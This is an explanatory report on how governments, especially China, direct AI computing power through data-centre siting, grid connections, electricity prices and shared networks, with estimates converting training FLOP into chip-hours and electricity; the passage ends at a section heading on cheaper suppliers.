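# State-directed computing for AI: data-centre siting, electricity prices, shared clusters, and who controls large training runs

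## What computing power is and how a government can direct it

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity of chips to do the arithmetic that AI models depend on, together with the servers, networks, buildings and electricity that keep the chips working. Private companies own most of it, but governments influence where it goes by approving sites and grid connections, setting or subsidising electricity prices, linking separate facilities into shared networks, paying for researchers' and firms' computing time, and attaching conditions to all of these. China does the most, under national plans that name the regions where data centres should be built. India, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the European Union and the United States run narrower programmes, most of which offer public machines or subsidised access to private ones.

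A government that directs compute also collects information, such as permits, meter readings and lists of users. Whether it can use that information to determine who controls a particular large training run depends on how developers make AI models and what hardware they need.

### Training a model and running it

An AI model such as the one behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called weights, plus the code that applies them to an input. Training searches for good weights. The model processes a batch of text or images, and a program measures how far its predictions were from the right answers, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This cycle repeats until the data or the budget runs out. Each adjustment consists of additions and multiplications on decimal numbers, which are called floating-point operations, or FLOP. The size of a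 training run is usually measured by its total FLOP, while computing speed is measured in FLOP per second.

Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that recent frontier training runs used around 10^26 operations. If everyone on Earth did one operation every second, it would take about 400 million years to do that many.

Inference means running a finished model, which leaves its weights unchanged. By Ostrovsky's figures, a chatbot's reply takes on the order of 10^14 operations, so a frontier training run involves as much arithmetic as a trillion replies. Inference still takes up most of the world's AI compute because popular services have so many users. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate from Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90% of its workload. Developers also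 use a lot of compute for experiments and for models they never release. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs account for less than a quarter of research and development compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Heavy chip use in a data centre is therefore, on its own, weak evidence of a large training run there.

### Why large runs need closely linked chips for months

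An accelerator is a chip that does very many of these operations at once. Graphics processing units, or GPUs, are the most common kind; Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend processors do the same job. Analysts now measure computing power in units of the H100, a GPU that the American company NVIDIA introduced in 2022. For example, the research institute Epoch AI converts other chips into "H100-equivalents" based on their rated speed, as its *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains.

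A single H100 would take about 800 years to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, so developers divide the work among many chips. A large model also does not fit on one chip. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, while a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. That would fill 25 chips, before counting the working data that training adds. Engineers split the model across a group of chips and run many such groups side by side, each on a different slice of the data. The chips have to sit close together because those within a group constantly exchange intermediate results, and the groups have to combine their corrections after each step so that every copy of the model continues from the same weights.

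A slow link anywhere in a cluster leaves expensive chips idle. NVIDIA lists 900 gigabytes per second for the H100's dedicated chip-to-chip link, seven times the speed of the general-purpose connection on the same chip. Ten thousand accelerators scattered over a province have the same theoretical combined speed as ten thousand in one hall, but they are much less useful for training a frontier model. Distance makes training harder but not impossible. Ostrovsky expects companies to connect several data centres by fibre-optic cable as single sites run short of power, since frontier training could need 10 GW by the end of the decade and the largest American power plant generates about 7 GW.

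Running the same chips for longer is the other way to get more arithmetic out of them. Epoch AI finds that the training time of leading language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. This growth cannot continue indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving and a developer who starts a very long run can finish behind a rival who started later with better ones. Epoch AI estimates that runs stop being worth lengthening at about nine months, with a 90% interval of roughly six to fourteen, and that frontier developers will reach this limit around 2027. Further growth would then have to come from more chips or more sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which studies how one state might check another's compliance with an AI treaty, similarly defines large-scale use as thousands of AI chips running for multiple months.

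### Converting between FLOP, chip-hours and electricity

Officials often know how much electricity a site draws, or how many chips it has, well before they know what anyone trained there. They can roughly estimate either of these figures from the other.

NVIDIA's datasheet lists the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common precision for training. That figure assumes the use of sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros. Ordinary training does not use the shortcut, so the relevant peak is half as high, about 990 trillion, or close to 10^15. No cluster sustains its peak, because chips wait for data and for one another. At 40% of peak, a planning assumption, each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. The actual percentage varies with the model and the network.

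This 40% is a chip's speed while it is running, as a share of its peak speed. It is separate from utilisation in the sense of how much of the available computing time is used, so a cluster can be in use 95% of the time while its chips run at 40% of their peak speed.

The datasheet gives a maximum power of 700 watts per chip. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a note on its methods, multiplies chip power by 1.82 to cover other server components, switches and storage. It then multiplies by the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data centre's total electricity use to that of its computing equipment. PUE averaged 1.14 at specialised AI data centres in the United States in 2023, which gives about 1,450 watts per chip, including servers and cooling.

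A chip running at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes 6.9 million chip-hours. At 1.4 kW per chip, this uses 9.7 million kilowatt-hours, or about 10 GWh.

| Size of run | H100 chip-hours | Electricity | Time on 10,000 chips | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | 10 GWh | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 70 million | 100 GWh | 290 days | 29 days |
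| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 350 million | 490 GWh | 4 years | 145 days |

On the same assumptions 10,000 chips draw 14 MW and 100,000 chips draw 140 MW.

The bottom row matches the largest training run for which there is a public estimate. As of September 2026, Epoch AI still listed this as Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI also estimates that the run used 246 million H100-hours and 310 GWh of electricity. Those figures imply about 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP per second and 1.26 kW per chip, so the rule of thumb overstates the chip-hours by some 40% and the electricity by nearly 60%. Lower-precision arithmetic could explain some of the difference, since the H100's peak speed doubles in 8-bit work. Epoch AI's analysts scaled up their numbers from what they knew about the preceding model, Grok 3, rather than measuring them.

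Other assumptions give a higher estimate. For a newer generation of NVIDIA systems at peak load, Epoch AI puts the whole facility's power at 2.44 times that of the chips. Applied to the H100, that ratio would give 1.7 kW per chip and 12 GWh for 10^25 FLOP. A fair range for H100-class hardware is therefore 6 to 12 GWh, and chips that do more arithmetic per watt would use less. An estimate based on a site's rated capacity instead of its metered consumption also needs adjusting downwards, because Epoch AI reports that average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity.

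Grok 4 reflects only what is publicly known, and the true maximum is probably higher. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a run one year after Grok 4 would use 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Enough hardware exists for a run of that size. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the capacity of the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. If its operator could use all of that capacity for one job at 40% of peak, the site would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in under five hours, so the threshold covers much more than frontier models.

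### Why compute looked governable

Sastry and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, made the best-known case for treating compute as a point of control. They argue, for four reasons, that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms and skilled people, the other things a developer needs.

Computing power is detectable because thousands of chips need a large building with heavy power and cooling, and such buildings require permits and show up on satellite images. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of only about 140 data centres above 100 MW in 2023. Compute is also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can cut off other users, and two users cannot have the same chip's time at once. A published algorithm, by contrast, cannot be recalled, as American officials discovered in the 1970s when they tried to restrict the RSA encryption method. Chips can also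 be counted, and anyone can look up their speeds and memory sizes, whereas talent cannot be measured this way. Few firms make the chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, NVIDIA held over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricated most of the advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, built the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC relied on.

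These properties hold less firmly in practice. A satellite image shows a building and its cooling plant but not what the machines inside are doing, and most large data centres host ordinary computing. Counting fails when chips are shipped under false papers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though other explanations are possible. The small number of suppliers gives leverage to the governments with jurisdiction over them, but for Beijing it is mostly a constraint and a reason to pay for domestic alternatives.

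A FLOP count is also an unstable measure of capability, because algorithms improve. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they become about three times more efficient each year, so a result that takes 10^26 FLOP this year may take a third of that next year. A fixed threshold therefore covers a shrinking share of the models it was meant to cover. Sastry and colleagues add that some narrow models, such as those in biology, may be dangerous with far less compute.

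Control over large computing clusters gives a government more influence over how an AI model is trained than over how it is used. Once trained, a model can run on relatively few chips, and anyone who steals or downloads its weights can make further copies.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues sort the possible uses of compute policy into three capacities, now a standard way to describe the subject.

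Visibility is the ability to know who is developing and using advanced AI, and it comes in degrees. Public sources can show which companies or countries have a lot of compute. A registry that tracks each chip from factory to data centre could show who owns it. Reports from cloud companies could identify the customer, who is often not the owner. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic relied almost entirely on machines that their cloud partners owned. Monitoring the workload itself would reveal the most. For example, internet traffic could help distinguish inference, which needs a constant connection to users, from training, which typically reads data stored on site. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government of training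 runs above 10^26 operations and owners to declare very large clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Allocation is the ability to change who has compute, and so which systems get built, when and by whom. Sastry and colleagues include public supercomputers and subsidised access. They also include attempts to favour defensive or beneficial projects, shift capacity between countries, change the overall pace of AI development, or pool resources in a joint international project. Administrators use the word more narrowly, to mean a decision that gives a named user a stated amount of computing time.

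Enforcement is the ability to respond when someone breaks a rule. Its examples are the most speculative: physical limits on how many chips can be networked together, hardware that an authority could disable remotely, and arrangements that require several parties to consent to a risky run. The categories overlap, since a government that withholds compute from an offender is using allocation as a penalty.

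Sastry and colleagues did not agree on which of these measures would be desirable, and their warnings apply especially to states that direct compute closely. A regulator's file on every large run would be a prime target for spies. Monitoring can invade privacy. An authority that can see all large clusters, decide who gets them and shut them off has a great deal of power over an important technology. The co-authors recommend exempting small-scale computing and adding procedural safeguards to any controls.

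### The levers in order

A government meets these capacities as a series of administrative decisions, roughly in the order in which a data centre comes into being.

1. Siting and grid connection. Land, permits and a power line determine where a cluster can exist and how large it can grow. A site with a 14 MW connection cannot run 100,000 H100s, whatever its owner intends.
2. The price of electricity. Discounts and direct supply from power stations can draw data centres to a region. Their effect on the decision to train at all is probably small. Epoch AI puts the cost of training Grok 4 at $490 million; at an assumed 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour, its 310 GWh would account for about $25 million of that.
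3. Shared networks. Where separately owned clusters use common software and standards, an operator can send jobs to idle machines elsewhere. This helps most with work that fits inside one cluster.
4. Allocation of computing time. The state can grant hours on public machines or pay part of a user's bill with a private provider. Credits for existing cloud services are quicker to set up, as Sastry and colleagues observe, but they can entrench the largest providers.
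5. Conditions and monitoring. A permit, tariff or grant can come with obligations to meet an efficiency standard, report users or install meters, and the threat of withdrawal gives those obligations force.

In Sastry and colleagues' terms, siting, prices, networks and grants are all mainly tools of allocation. Visibility is partly a by-product, because applicants have to give the state information to get what they want. Enforcement depends on the conditions attached and on whether officials are willing to act on them.

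### Who decides in China

No single Chinese agency controls all five levers. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central government's economic planning agency, has the widest reach. It leads the selection of national computing hubs, the regions Beijing designates for concentrated data-centre construction, and sets the framework for electricity prices.

The National Data Administration, which began work in 2023 under the NDRC's management, is responsible for connecting the hubs into a network. It is building a national platform to monitor and schedule computing resources, according to *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026) in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. A technical committee on data standards has issued nine documents so that different kinds of cluster can connect to it. A test version at Pengcheng Laboratory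 in Shenzhen covers 1.37 million PFLOPS (one PFLOPS is 10^15 FLOP per second), or about 72% of the country's AI computing capacity. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, which People's Daily does not specify, it equals the rated peak speed of about 1.4 million H100s.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates telecommunications and the electronics industry. It licenses companies that sell data-centre and cloud services and issues technical and efficiency requirements for their facilities, such as those in its 2021 three-year plan for new data centres. Ye (2025), in *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*, reports that the average PUE of Chinese data centres fell from 1.54 to 1.48 in the last year of that plan, and that the government then set a target of 1.25 for large sites by 2025. A run of 10^25 FLOP on H100-class chips uses about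 13 GWh of electricity at a PUE of 1.48, compared with 10 GWh at 1.14.

Provinces and cities turn national plans into data-centre sites. They provide land, handle local approvals, and add their own money and rules. Their priorities differ, according to Ye: Inner Mongolia encourages developers to pair data centres with wind and solar farms, Beijing's city government subsidises efficiency improvements, and Guangdong has moved some facilities under the sea to save on cooling. Beijing, Ningxia and Gansu also impose water-efficiency requirements and are phasing out wasteful sites.

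The division of authority over the network is unsettled. Zhang Huawei, who manages the scheduling platform of the state-owned carrier China Mobile, told People's Daily in June 2026 that China still had to work out in practice how to schedule computing resources, how to share the proceeds and whether it needs a unified scheduling authority.

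## Deciding where AI data centres are built and connected to the grid

China has a detailed national scheme for placing data centres. Most of the country's users live in the east and south, where land and power are expensive, while the north and west have surplus wind and solar power and a cooler climate. The state can send electricity east over transmission lines or send data west over optical fibre. The "East Data, West Computing" project sends data west for work that can tolerate the delay caused by distance.

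### Eight hubs and two kinds of work

In May 2021 China's National Development and Reform Commission and three other agencies issued the *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, an implementation plan that names eight regions as computing hubs. Four have large populations and heavy demand for computing, and their data centres mainly serve that demand. The other four have renewable energy and a suitable climate, and planners wanted them to take non-urgent work from the whole country, such as offline analysis and backup storage.

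By early 2022 the Chinese government had approved all eight hubs and ten data-centre clusters inside them. A cluster here is a district set aside for many data centres, whose machines need not be linked to run a single job. China Daily's *National computing network to synergize east and west* (2022) lists the hubs, and an equipment vendor's article on the news site Huanqiu names the clusters.

| Hub | Data-centre districts | Role in the 2021 plan |
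|---|---|---|
| Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Local demand |
| Yangtze River Delta | Demonstration zone for green development; Wuhu | Local demand |
| Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao | Shaoguan | Local demand |
| Chengdu–Chongqing | Tianfu; Chongqing | Local demand |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Non-urgent national work |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Non-urgent national work |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Non-urgent national work |
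| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Non-urgent national work |

To prevent a rush of speculative building, the planners allowed at most two districts in a hub that crosses provincial borders and one in a hub within a single province. To attract projects to the districts, they offered qualifying ones help in obtaining energy-consumption quotas, which mattered because provinces had limits on energy use. The state would also give the hubs priority for new internet exchange points.

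Half of the hubs are therefore in places where companies would probably have built data centres anyway. A company can build in a national hub without moving its computing west, for example by choosing Zhangjiakou, just north-west of Beijing.

### What can run far from its users

Latency is the time a signal takes to travel between two points. The 2021 plan limits one-way latency to 20 milliseconds for the hub districts and 10 for data centres inside cities. It reserves the city sites for uses such as high-frequency trading, connected vehicles and virtual reality. Light travels about 200 kilometres through fibre in a millisecond, so a signal could cover up to 4,000 kilometres of cable in 20 milliseconds, though delays from switching equipment shorten that distance.

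The network now roughly meets the wider limit. *从“建算力”到“织算网”我国算力建设将转向新阶段* (2026), from the state broadcaster CCTV, reports that the eight hubs are within 20 milliseconds of one another and that signals from Chengdu–Chongqing, the best-connected hub, reach the others within 12.4 milliseconds. *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports a latency of no more than 5 milliseconds between Inner Mongolia and Beijing.

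Training suits a distant site because the developer can send the data once and then wait for the result. A training set of 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, takes up about 60 terabytes at four bytes per token. A connection of 100 gigabits per second carries that in about 80 minutes. If all the chips are in Inner Mongolia, the constant traffic between them stays inside the site, and a few extra milliseconds of delay to Beijing make no difference to the run.

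In *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026), Zhang Xianghong, who leads a national working group on data-infrastructure standards, says that large-model training and film rendering can wait in a queue, but remote surgery cannot. Some rendering has already moved to Guizhou, where a computing centre supplied the processing for more than 40% of the effects shots in the animated film *Ne Zha 2*, according to Qi (2025), in *推动算力电力协同 提升数据中心绿电使用比例*.

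It is less clear where inference should go. The 2021 plan lists it among the services that need frequent, fast exchanges with users. That is true of a model that controls a vehicle, but a chatbot takes seconds to write a reply, and its user would not notice another 20 milliseconds each way. So latency alone gives little reason to keep most chatbot computing in the east, and Chongqing's plan, described below, would put a good deal of it in Xinjiang.

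### The targets for 2025

The early results were modest. Huanqiu's *东数”真正“西算”还要过几关* (2023) reported that about 80% of the data centres in use in 2023 were still in or around populous, developed areas. That December, five government bodies issued an implementation plan that aimed for the hubs to account for more than 60% of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025 (Xinhua, *China accelerates building of national computing power network*, 2023).

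The Chinese government's July 2024 action plan for low-carbon data centres (*数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*) repeats that target and adds others. It also calls the national layout a "rigid constraint" and directs new large data centres to the hub districts first. Officials can apply this through the energy-saving review, in which they examine a proposed project's efficiency and its plans for renewable power before deciding whether to approve it.

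| Target for the end of 2025 | Evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Average PUE below 1.5 nationally | 1.48 by the end of 2023 | Yes, before officials set it |
| PUE of at most 1.2 for projects in hubs | 1.3 for new centres in Chongqing in 2025 | Not everywhere |
| At least 60% of racks in use nationally | No clear national figure | Unknown |
| Hubs take over 60% of new capacity | Hubs held over 80% of AI capacity in March 2026 | Very probably |
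| Over 80% green electricity in new hub centres | Officials still describe this as under way | Unproven |

The national efficiency target required no improvement, given Ye's PUE figure of 1.48, but the limit for hub projects was demanding and stricter than the 1.25 that applied when the hubs began. According to Qi, an official of the National Data Administration put the average across the hub districts at about 1.3 in March 2025, but that average includes older buildings. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026) reports a PUE of 1.3 for the city's new data centres in 2025. The city expects to reach 1.2 only in 2027, two years late.

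The utilisation target is based on the number of racks in use divided by the total number of racks, the definition given in the Chinese government's official glossary (*名词解释*). A hall whose racks were full of idle accelerators would score 100%, so even a clear national result would be a poor measure of how much computing was being done.

Wang and Wu's figure of 80% is the hubs' share of all AI capacity standing in March 2026, whereas the target concerned additions. Published capacity figures imply that the hubs received at least about 65% of the AI capacity added in the nine months to March 2026. Xinhua's capacity figure for June 2026 and its growth rate imply about 790 EFLOPS of AI computing in June 2025 (one EFLOPS is 10^18 FLOP per second). CCTV gives 1,880 EFLOPS for the end of March 2026, of which the hubs had at least 1,500. Even if the hubs already had all 790 in June 2025, they must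 have received at least 710 of the 1,090 added by the end of March. This calculation leaves out ordinary computing, which the target included, and assumes that officials did not change how they count.

Electricity use is better evidence of a move west. Wang (2026), in *去年我国已建成四十二个万卡级智算集群*, reports National Energy Administration figures showing that data centres' electricity use grew over the past three years by an average of 33.3% a year in the Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei hub and 66.5% a year in Inner Mongolia. At those rates, use rose to about 2.4 times its starting level in the first and 4.6 times in the second. Not all of the growth comes from AI, but the balance of data-centre electricity use is clearly shifting towards Inner Mongolia.

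### How green the electricity is

Renewables supplied 11% of the electricity used by China's data centres in 2023, and the authorities aim for four-fifths by 2030, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne (2026). Chinese officials usually cite the 80% rule for new data centres in the hubs. The 11% figure is compatible with that rule because it covers every data centre in the country, while the rule covers only recent ones in eight regions.

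The target for 2030 is less firm than the Reuters report suggests. The July 2024 action plan includes only a further increase in renewable use by 2030, without a number. The government issued another plan, on AI and energy, in 2026. Xinhua's *China to boost mutual empowerment of AI, energy* (2026) likewise describes that plan's 2030 goal as a significant increase in clean supply. Someone may have wrongly extended the hub rule to the whole sector.

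Meeting the hub rule would not bring the whole sector to 80% renewable power unless older data centres switched as well. China's data centres used 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to the energy administration. Pei Shanpeng, a director at the state-owned generator State Power Investment Corporation, expects demand to grow by 300 to 500 billion kilowatt-hours between 2026 and 2030. If 80% of that added demand were met by renewables and the existing load stayed at 11%, renewables would supply 55–62% of the total in 2030.

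The claim in some Chinese accounts that most new hub data centres already get more than 80% of their power from green electricity is doubtful. Qi reports that in March 2025 the National Data Administration still described 80% as something to strive for that year and had yet to set up a system for counting green electricity. In May 2026, five months after the deadline, the energy administration reported that the requirement was being carried out at a faster pace. Chongqing's table of indicators lists 80% as the target for 2026 and 2027 but gives no figure for 2025.

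The 80% rule is best read as a rule about purchasing, and much depends on which purchases count as green power. A data centre can take power over a dedicated line from a wind farm, sign a contract for renewable power delivered through the public grid, or buy certificates for renewable electricity that someone else has used. Officials encourage all three. Fishman, an analyst at the Lantau Group, told Yicai Global (*China's AI Computing Boom Tests the Limits of Green Power, Experts Say*) that there would be gaps between the green power that individual data centres claim and what the grid supplies.

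### Computing as planned infrastructure

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026–2030, commits the government to extending "East Data, West Computing", building a nationwide computing network and setting up a platform to monitor and schedule capacity. The computing entry has no numerical targets, although the same chapter includes them for other infrastructure, such as 110 GW of nuclear power and 500,000 advanced 5G base stations.

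The energy plan that followed in late June 2026 treats computing as a source of electricity demand, which planners should connect to clean supply, including by direct lines. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, observes that the previous plan treated data centres as buildings to be constructed efficiently. The largest groups of data centres are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, and companies may build more in Qinghai and Xinjiang. Ma notes that these regions have the highest rates of curtailment, meaning that wind and solar plants there must often cut output because the grid cannot take it. He thinks Beijing wants computing to absorb the surplus while other countries object to China's exports of solar panels.

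Data centres are hard for wind and solar farms to supply, though. Pei told an industry conference that they can barely adjust their load, because companies that have paid for expensive GPUs want to run them as hard as possible. A training run can wait for its turn on a cluster, but once it has started, its operator has little reason to slow it down when the wind drops, so the data centre needs batteries or the grid. According to the Reuters report, grid companies also object to direct lines because they would sell less electricity and find it harder to recover what they have spent on the network. Wang Zelin of a State Grid research institute estimates that if data centres could adjust even 15% of their load, the pressure to expand the grid would ease considerably over the next three to five years.

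The political leadership has since raised the status of computing. On 28 April 2026 the Politburo, the Communist Party's second-highest decision-making body, called for more planning and construction of water networks, power grids, computing infrastructure, communications networks, urban underground pipelines and logistics systems, according to China Daily's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting on economic situation and work* (2026). Officials now call these the "six networks". In June the NDRC promised guidelines that would break the work into annual tasks with deadlines, according to the Chinese government's *A 1-Minute Guide to China's "Six Networks"* (2026).

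In August the NDRC set up a coordination mechanism that brings together grid operators, telecoms companies and suppliers of computing. Caixin Global (2026) reports that it was also working on finance for the six networks, which officials expect to attract 25 trillion yuan ($3.7 trillion) over five years. That sum includes reservoirs and sewers, so it does not show how much will be spent on AI. The more important change for data centres may be that companies building power lines and companies building computing halls are now subject to the same planning process. The national layout has also expanded to what Xinhua calls "8+10+3", which consists of the eight hubs, the ten districts and three zones for coordinating computing with electricity.

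### What the national total measures

China had 2,185 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing" (computing on accelerators) in June 2026, up 177% in a year, according to Xinhua. The figure is a sum of rated speeds and does not translate directly into a number of chips.

Xinhua does not specify the arithmetic format of the Chinese total. The H100's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic is half its 8-bit speed and about 15 times its ordinary 32-bit speed, so the total could equal 1.1 million H100s if it is in 8-bit, 2.2 million in 16-bit or 33 million in 32-bit. The 32-bit reading is implausible and 16-bit is the most likely, but Chinese officials do not always use the same format. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization used 16-bit for an AI computing target in one plan and 32-bit in another plan for the city's data centres in general.

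The total also depends on what officials count. For 2022, CAICT's *中国算力发展指数白皮书* (2023), a white paper from a state research institute, gives a national figure of 180 EFLOPS for data centres in operation and 302 EFLOPS based on six years of server shipments. Both figures combine ordinary processors with accelerators, so neither is a baseline for the 2026 total.

The number of large training runs China could carry out depends more on how many big, closely linked clusters it has than on its total computing capacity. Wang reports that China had built 42 clusters in the ten-thousand-accelerator class by the end of 2025. Each could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about a month if its chips matched the H100, but many use slower domestic chips and would need longer.

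### Chongqing's computing base in Xinjiang

Chongqing, a municipality of some 30 million people in the south-west, is part of a hub. In June 2026 its government published a plan to draw on computing in Xinjiang, which is outside the eight hubs but has abundant wind and solar power. The plan, which also reported the city's efficiency figures, shows how a transfer between regions would work.

Companies would invest on commercial terms in a "Chongqing (Xinjiang) computing base" and build a cluster of at least 10,000 accelerators there. Chongqing's municipal government describes the base as a low-cost "token factory", meaning it would produce chatbot replies and similar output in bulk. Chongqing and Xinjiang would lay a high-speed data link along two separate routes, so that a single cut cable would not sever it. A scheduling platform run from Chongqing would match the city's users with available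 machines.

Distance is not a major obstacle to running Chongqing's computing in Xinjiang. Ürümqi, Xinjiang's capital, is about 2,300 kilometres from Chongqing, so light in a fibre takes at least 12 milliseconds to travel between them. That is fast enough for nearly everything except the services that the 2021 plan kept inside cities. As well as using computing in Xinjiang, Chongqing intends to import electricity from there. Moving the computing avoids some of the cost of long-distance transmission, which Ye identifies as an obstacle to trading green power between provinces, but it also moves the demand for cooling water to a dry region.

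Chongqing wants to increase the AI computing it can schedule from 30,000 PFLOPS in 2025 to 50,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2027. At 16-bit precision, the 2027 target equals about 100,000 H100s. The targets do not distinguish between machines in Chongqing and those in Xinjiang. It is also unclear whether the hub rules on efficiency and green power would bind a base outside the hubs.

The arrangement divides control over one cluster among several parties. Authorities in Xinjiang approve the land and the power connection, a company owns the chips, and officials in Chongqing oversee the platform that finds the users. An observer could infer very little from the machines' location about who was training a model on them.

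### Fast connections and rationed ones

Any large data centre needs an agreement with a grid company that sets how many megawatts it may draw. Engineers first check whether the existing lines and substations can carry the load. If they can't, the applicant may wait years for new ones. A government can move projects up the queue for grid connections or refuse them.

Britain and the United States have tried to shorten the wait at chosen sites. In January 2025 the British government announced AI Growth Zones, where it helps developers get planning permission and power, and named Culham in Oxfordshire as the first. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy picked four of its own sites for private data centres and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. Both schemes influence where data centres are built without limiting the total, since a company that does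 not get a site can still apply elsewhere.

Singapore, which has little land and few renewable resources, rations data-centre capacity. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019, reopened applications in 2022, and in July 2023 provisionally awarded about 80 MW to four bidders in a competition judged partly on energy efficiency. Rationing gives the government firm control over the national total, although developers can build across the border in Malaysia. The capacity awarded is still enough for large training runs. At 1.4 kW per chip, 80 MW would power about 57,000 H100s, and a quarter of those chips could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about three weeks.

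China combines the two approaches. Under the July 2024 action plan, local officials should speed up energy reviews for AI computing centres that belong to the national layout and make sure they get power. Cities where less than half of the racks in data centres at least a year old are in use should, in principle, plan no more large data centres. The second rule restrains speculative building, but because it counts all racks, a city with many half-empty halls built for ordinary servers could fall below the threshold even while its companies were short of accelerators.

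## Setting the price of electricity

A data centre's grid connection limits how much power it can draw, and the price of that power affects how much the centre costs to run. A business's electricity bill covers generation, use of the grid, and taxes or surcharges. Governments can reduce any of these or refund part of the bill afterwards.

China no longer fixes a single price for large users. Under the Guizhou Energy Administration's draft trading plan, *贵州省2026年电力市场化交易实施方案*, every business in the province connected at 10 kilovolts or above buys its electricity on the market, as national policy requires. Officials still influence what these businesses pay, because the NDRC sets the charges for using the grid, and national and provincial agencies decide which generators a customer may buy from and who receives a subsidy.

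### Regional prices

Electricity costs data centres far less in the north and west than near the coast. Zhang Jianxue, a manager at China Mobile's computing centre in Inner Mongolia, says data centres there pay about 0.33 yuan (4.8 US cents) per kilowatt-hour with all charges included. Those in the Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei and Yangtze River Delta regions pay 0.76 to 0.80 yuan, Global Times reports.

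Other estimates differ, mostly over the eastern price. In United Daily News's *大陸布局算力 資料中心西移*, Wang Chaoyang, who runs data centres for Alibaba, puts the price in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, at 0.32 to 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, half to two-thirds of the price in the main eastern cities. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) gives a similar price for Ulanqab but a larger saving, 5 billion yuan a year for a 1 GW data centre. That is 0.57 yuan for each of the 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours such a site would use. Chen (2026), in *“Token工厂”，为何是甘肃庆阳？*, quotes a China Mobile manager in Qingyang, Gansu's data-centre district, who pays 0.398 yuan and thinks electricity in the east costs 0.2 to 0.3 yuan more. Fortune (2026) reports the widest gap, with prices as low as 5 US cents in provinces such as Ningxia and Gansu, compared with 25 cents in Beijing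 or Shanghai.

| Western location | Price there (yuan per kWh) | Eastern price, stated or implied | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia | 0.33 | 0.76–0.80 | 0.43–0.47 |
| Ulanqab, from Wang's comparison | 0.32–0.35 | 0.48–0.70 | 0.16–0.35 |
| Ulanqab, from the saving at a 1 GW site | 0.30–0.35 | About 0.9 | 0.57 |
| Qingyang | 0.398 | 0.6–0.7 | 0.2–0.3 |
| Ningxia and Gansu | 0.34 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

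The eastern electricity price reported in Fortune is about twice the next highest and is probably wrong. In the other sources, electricity is also cheaper in the west, but the size of the gap varies. Zhang's figure of about 0.45 yuan is in the upper half of the plausible range, and he works for a company that sells computing in Inner Mongolia, so calculations that use his figure may overstate the benefit of moving west.

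Companies have moved anyway. Caixin Global reports that data services in Ulanqab used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, 85% more than a year earlier. That is an average draw of about 900 MW. Chen found that several developers of large models had transferred part of their training to Qingyang, where China Mobile's tenants include the AI companies MiniMax and Kimi. Ulanqab has other attractions besides price. It is cold and dry, signals take about 4 milliseconds to travel to Beijing and back, and a builder can put up a prefabricated data centre there in 100 days.

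Gao Wen, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, argues that a sustainable computing network needs electricity at no more than 0.3 yuan. Even the price Zhang gives for Inner Mongolia is slightly above that.

### Cheaper suppliers and dedicated lines

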